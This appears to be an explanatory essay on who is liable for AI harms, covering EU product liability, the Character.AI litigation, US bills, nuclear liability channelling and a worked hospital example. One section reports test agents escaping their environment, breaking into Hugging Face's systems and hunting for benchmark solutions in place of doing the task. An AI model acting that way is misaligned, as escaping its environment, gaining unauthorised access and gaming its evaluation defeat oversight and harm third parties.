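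The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It presumes that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove her case even after B discloses everything, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. B may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

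These rules do not help her against the hospital, because national law governs claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

#### Defences and limits

B can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence. A can argue that B's design of the assistant caused the fault. To settle such an argument, Hacker and Holweg suggest that an expert run the same letters through both versions of the model, which is possible if A keeps a copy of the original. If the original ranks SOB letters correctly, the fault probably came from B's training.

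A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Control includes changes the manufacturer authorised others to make. If B's contract lets C choose the inference software, B may be liable for a defect caused by C's rounding.

Only people can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The hospital could not use it to recover the cost of rereading thousands of letters. Companies may not use contracts to exclude their liability to people who can claim, and where several companies are liable, they may be jointly and severally liable. A company that pays can claim against the others, except against a small software firm whose customer has agreed by contract not to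 reclaim the money. If B is a large company that uses a start-up's component on those terms, B bears the start-up's share.

The Directive does little about companies that cannot pay. If every liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, member states may set up a compensation scheme, but they do not have to.

### Google as a component supplier

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and the most important test so far of a component supplier's liability for AI ended without a trial. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before starting the company.

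In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. At that stage, American courts assume that the allegations in the complaint are true. The judge decided whether Garcia's allegations would support those claims if she proved them, and made no findings of fact.

Florida law makes the supplier of a component liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind the app, and that Google's computing services were necessary to run it. The judge accepted that these allegations described a component supplier. She added that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to have used technology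 similar to what Google had made public.

She also let Garcia argue that Google knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. This claim requires actual knowledge, and Garcia pointed to Google's own research on the dangers of its chatbots. It also requires substantial help, and routine business services do not count. According to the complaint, Google tailored its services to the start-up's needs. C probably offers the hospital's supplier the same hosting as its other customers, so it would be in a stronger position than Google was.

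Two other parts of the ruling affect anyone who builds on a model. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution.

Google strongly disagreed. Its spokesperson said in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that all the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. The terms were not public, and Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* said the agreement was in principle and still needed court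 approval. If it is approved, no jury will decide in these cases whether Google supplied a component.

The case also shows why an injured person wants to be able to sue a supplier. By October, Harrison Dupré (2026) had reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt. A family that could sue only the maker of the app would now be competing with the company's other creditors.

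### Blaming the AI, and two federal bills

A company might argue that nobody is liable because the AI acted by itself. Air Canada made a version of this argument in 2024, after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

California has put that result into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This covers every role in the hospital example. The law does not make anyone strictly liable, and defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with others. In practice, the dispute returns to what people did, including who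 tested the assistant and who ignored the nurses.

Two bills in the US Congress would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or missing warnings. An organisation using another's system would become liable like a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead shield developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish the tools' specifications and known limits.

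In the hospital example, the RISE Act would let A use its documentation as a defence. If A had published a warning about abbreviations, the hospital's doctors would tend to bear the cost of a missed letter. That is reasonable if the doctors can act on the warning, but not if it is one line in a 90-page document. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

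### The Hugging Face breach

A breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has become the leading American test of a developer's liability for what its agents do. The breach also led Anthropic to search its own records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents find and exploit software flaws, when its agents escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

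IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They believe the agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions and looked for those instead of solving the set task. The agents used two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software. One exposed passwords and other credentials, and the other let the agents run their own code. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to such benchmarks.

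On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities. He claims OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. He also claims OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the remedies he wants, including court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves.

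Bonta's case depends heavily on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. He calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Blycha and colleagues argue that unpredictable software does not excuse its owner, because courts generally ask whether somebody could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. After several published cases of agents leaving their test environments, a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen another escape.

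An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A common problem is not a legal defence by itself, because a court can find every laboratory careless if they all use weak test environments.

Newspapers most often repeat the figure of 80 incidents. California says that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly reported 27 such cases. Losing control includes events much less serious than a break-in, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

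| Statement | Who makes it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both companies accept it |
| The agents used two flaws in Hugging Face's software | Hugging Face | The company's own investigation |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | California, citing OpenAI's answers to investigators | Allegation |
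| An agent escaped on 20 September, and its training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected this | California | Allegation |
| The July attack was foreseeable | California | Allegation that no court has tested |
| OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance | California | Legal claim that no court has decided |
| Google supplied a component of Character.AI | Megan Garcia | Google denied it, and the parties settled |

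The allegation about 20 September could matter as much as the breach. If it is true, OpenAI's monitoring worked within minutes, but the run continued until people intervened. A court could treat that delay as a separate failure of care, just as it might blame a hospital that received E's warning on Friday and left the assistant running until Monday.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the breach in August. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

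California's lawsuit is meant to punish OpenAI and change its conduct, but it would not repay Hugging Face for its investigation and repairs. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim. The new EU rules would not help Hugging Face, even if the breach had happened in Europe after December, because they protect people, not companies.

### Channelling in nuclear law

Nuclear law avoids most of these disputes by deciding before any accident who will pay. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 place liability for a nuclear accident on the operator of the installation, whether or not it was at fault. Under this rule, which lawyers call legal channelling, victims have no claim against the companies that designed the reactor, supplied its pumps or wrote its software. The operator must carry insurance or other financial cover. Under the Paris rules in force since 2022,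 its liability must be at least €700 million.

After a nuclear accident, the operator can recover money only from a supplier whose written contract allows it or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. The new EU product liability rules do not change this, because they exclude nuclear accidents that the conventions cover. A company whose defective software helped to cause such an accident would therefore normally owe the victims nothing.

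The United States reaches a similar result through what lawyers call economic channelling. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a court may still hold a reactor's designer liable, but the financial cover that the operator must arrange pays the damages, whoever is liable. Each commercial reactor site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others work.

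#### Why lawmakers chose it

A reactor accident may harm thousands of people and destroy much of the evidence. Under channelling, victims need to prove only that the accident caused their loss. Otherwise, each victim might have to show whether a valve, a weld or an operator's mistake caused the accident, and sue companies in several countries.

The other reason for channelling was that insurers limit how much cover they provide for a single accident. If 50 suppliers each needed €700 million of cover for the same reactor, they would together need €35 billion of insurance against one event. Channelling lets insurers put their whole capacity into one policy. There was also a commercial motive, since American manufacturers did not want to export reactors if a foreign accident could bankrupt them.

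#### What suppliers lose

One objection is that a supplier that will never pay for an accident has less reason to be careful. A pump maker still wants to sell more pumps, and the operator can reject bad ones, but both pressures are weaker than the prospect of having to pay.

India's 2010 nuclear liability law addressed this objection by letting operators recover from suppliers of defective equipment, partly because of public memory of the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed away, and in December 2025 India replaced the law with one that omits this right. The suppliers' reluctance suggests that the threat of having to pay does affect them, but it doesn't show whether that threat would have led them to build safer equipment.

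In 1988 the US Congress restored some of the pressure to work safely in another way, by letting the Department of Energy fine its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. The department covers the contractors' nuclear liability, so they will not have to compensate victims, but they can lose money for unsafe work before anyone is hurt.

### Proposals to channel liability for AI

Cristian Trout proposed a version for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would have a limit, and they would have to insure it. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as he argues they did in the nuclear industry.

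His plan would not help the breathless patient, since a badly ranked referral is not a catastrophe. It is better suited to a disaster that arises from the model itself, because the developer decides how to train the model and whether to release it. It also avoids relying on thousands of operators, many of them small.

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for liability to be placed closer to the accident, with strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Its definition of an operator included companies that provide the technology and continuing support, and an operator that paid could claim from others, so liability would not have fallen on one party alone. The Commission did not adopt the plan.

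The general approach of nuclear law is easier to copy than its details. A government knows where every reactor is and licenses its operator, but anybody can download an open-weight model and become its operator. Channelling all liability to such operators would often leave victims with a defendant that cannot pay. Channelling it all to A would make A pay for uses it cannot see or prevent, and A might respond by no longer publishing its weights. Some people would welcome that, but lawmakers should choose it openly, not bring it about as a side effect of a liability rule.

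Insurance is also less certain for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear insurers know roughly how much a reactor accident could cost, but insurers have a much shorter record for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether whoever deploys an AI agent should be strictly liable. They warn that the exposure could keep companies from using agents at all if there is no practical way to manage and insure it. They have an interest in that conclusion because they are promoting a system for registering and controlling agents, but a hospital that cannot buy cover would face this problem.

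### Ten million euros of harm

Suppose the SOB fault harms 40 patients and each loses €250,000, for a total of €10 million. A court holds all four organisations liable and divides the fault among them. A gets 20% because it knew that its model handled abbreviations badly and did not disclose this. B gets 50% for training on poor records and skipping the test on the hospital's letters. C gets 10% for losing the logs that would have revealed the problem, and the hospital gets 20% for ignoring its nurses' complaints. B is a small company that can pay only €1 million.

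| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Hospital pays | Patients receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | €2m | €1m | €1m | €2m | €6m |
| Joint and several liability | €3.6m | €1m | €1.8m | €3.6m | €10m |
| Channelling to the insured hospital | €0 | €0 | €0 | €10m, through its insurer | €10m |

If each organisation owes only its own share, B owes €5 million but pays €1 million. The patients bear the missing €4 million, so each receives €150,000 instead of €250,000. They had no part in choosing B and could not have checked its accounts.

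With joint and several liability, the patients recover everything and the other three parties cover B's shortfall. The table assumes that they divide the €4 million in proportion to their own fault, which is 2 to 1 to 2 for A, C and the hospital. A and the hospital therefore each pay an extra €1.6 million and C pays an extra €0.8 million. Not every legal system divides the shortfall this way. Suppose the patients collect the full €10 million from C because it is the richest. If C can reclaim only each party's original share, it gets €2 million from A, €2 million from the hospital and €1 million from B. C then bears €5 million, half of the total, although it had only 10% of the fault.

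Indemnities can change the figures again. If the hospital signed C's standard terms and promised to cover C's losses, it would pay C's €1.8 million as well as its own €3.6 million, or €5.4 million in all. The patients would still receive €10 million.

Channelling gives the patients the same amount with a single claim, and they don't need to prove who was at fault. It also avoids years of argument over whether C's share should be 10% or 15%. But if the hospital could raise only €5 million from its insurance and its own funds, the patients would receive less than under the first rule.

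#### Who has a reason to prevent it

Suppose the chance of such an accident is 2 in 1,000 each year, and B could halve it with an extra test that costs €3,000 a year. The test is worth doing because it would prevent €10,000 of expected harm a year (0.001 × €10 million). Each organisation's expected yearly saving is a thousandth of its payment in the table.

The test would save B €1,000, so B has no financial reason to spend €3,000 on it. If B could pay its full share of €5 million, the test would save it €5,000, so B would run it. B's lack of money weakens its reason to be careful, and neither of the first two rules corrects that.

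Joint and several liability does give the others a reason to act. A and the hospital would each save €3,600 from B's test, so either could profitably pay for it alone. Under the first rule each would save only €2,000, and they would have to agree to share the cost. Joint and several liability would also give them a reason to check B's finances before working with it, or to require it to buy insurance. But it can deter useful partners. C earns little from hosting one hospital's assistant and may refuse the work, or charge much more, if it could have to pay €5 million for somebody else's mistake.

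Under channelling, A, B and C save nothing by preventing the accident, which illustrates the objection to nuclear channelling. The whole €10,000 saving goes to the hospital and its insurer. That gives them a strong reason to pay for the test, but someone at the hospital or the insurer has to know the test is possible and be able to make B run it. The hospital will also care less if its premium stays the same whatever it does. An insurer could make the test a condition of cover, or require the hospital to pay the first €500,000 of any loss itself.

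### Whether the payer should hold safety authority

If the hospital must pay for every accident, it should also be able to set requirements for the assistant and stop it. Otherwise it would carry B's risk with no way to reduce it. If C had authority without liability, it could decide when to install new software knowing that somebody else would pay for a mistake.

Ordinary fault rules can separate these two things. A hospital might follow legal advice not to examine B's testing, in case a court later decides that the hospital should have noticed the gap, much as petrochemical plants kept their distance from contract workers. Channelling removes this reason not to check, since the hospital pays either way.

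But liability does not give the payer the expertise to judge B's test reports. An insurer with several hospital customers might be better able than a single hospital to employ someone with that expertise. The payer also has a reason to play down faults, because each one may lead to claims. An outside evaluator or regulator should therefore see the incident records too.

An organisation that has both safety authority and liability can still take too little care. TEPCO had authority over safety at Fukushima, and Japanese law made it liable without limit for a nuclear accident, but it put off raising the plant's defences. The law required it to have ¥120 billion of cover for the site. Compensation has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and TEPCO could pay only with large-scale support from the state. The companies that built the reactors did not have to compensate the victims.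 For a very large accident, any company's liability is effectively limited to what it can pay, so a regulator has to require the precautions that liability no longer encourages.

The new EU rules create a different mismatch for the hospital's assistant, because B is strictly liable as its manufacturer even if their contracts give the hospital safety authority. Suppose B advises the hospital to send letters containing SOB to a nurse, and the hospital refuses because it is short of staff. If the assistant was defective, the hospital's mistake does not reduce what B owes the patient. B can then try to recover money from the hospital, as far as national law and their contract allow.

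B should therefore keep some power over the use of its product, even where the hospital is the controlling party. Until it repairs the fault, B could have the software automatically send SOB letters to a nurse. It could also reserve the right to withdraw any version it considers unsafe. The hospital could add its own precautions but could not remove B's without B's written agreement. Before accepting these terms, the hospital would want B to give notice of any withdrawal and carry enough insurance to pay more than €1 million.
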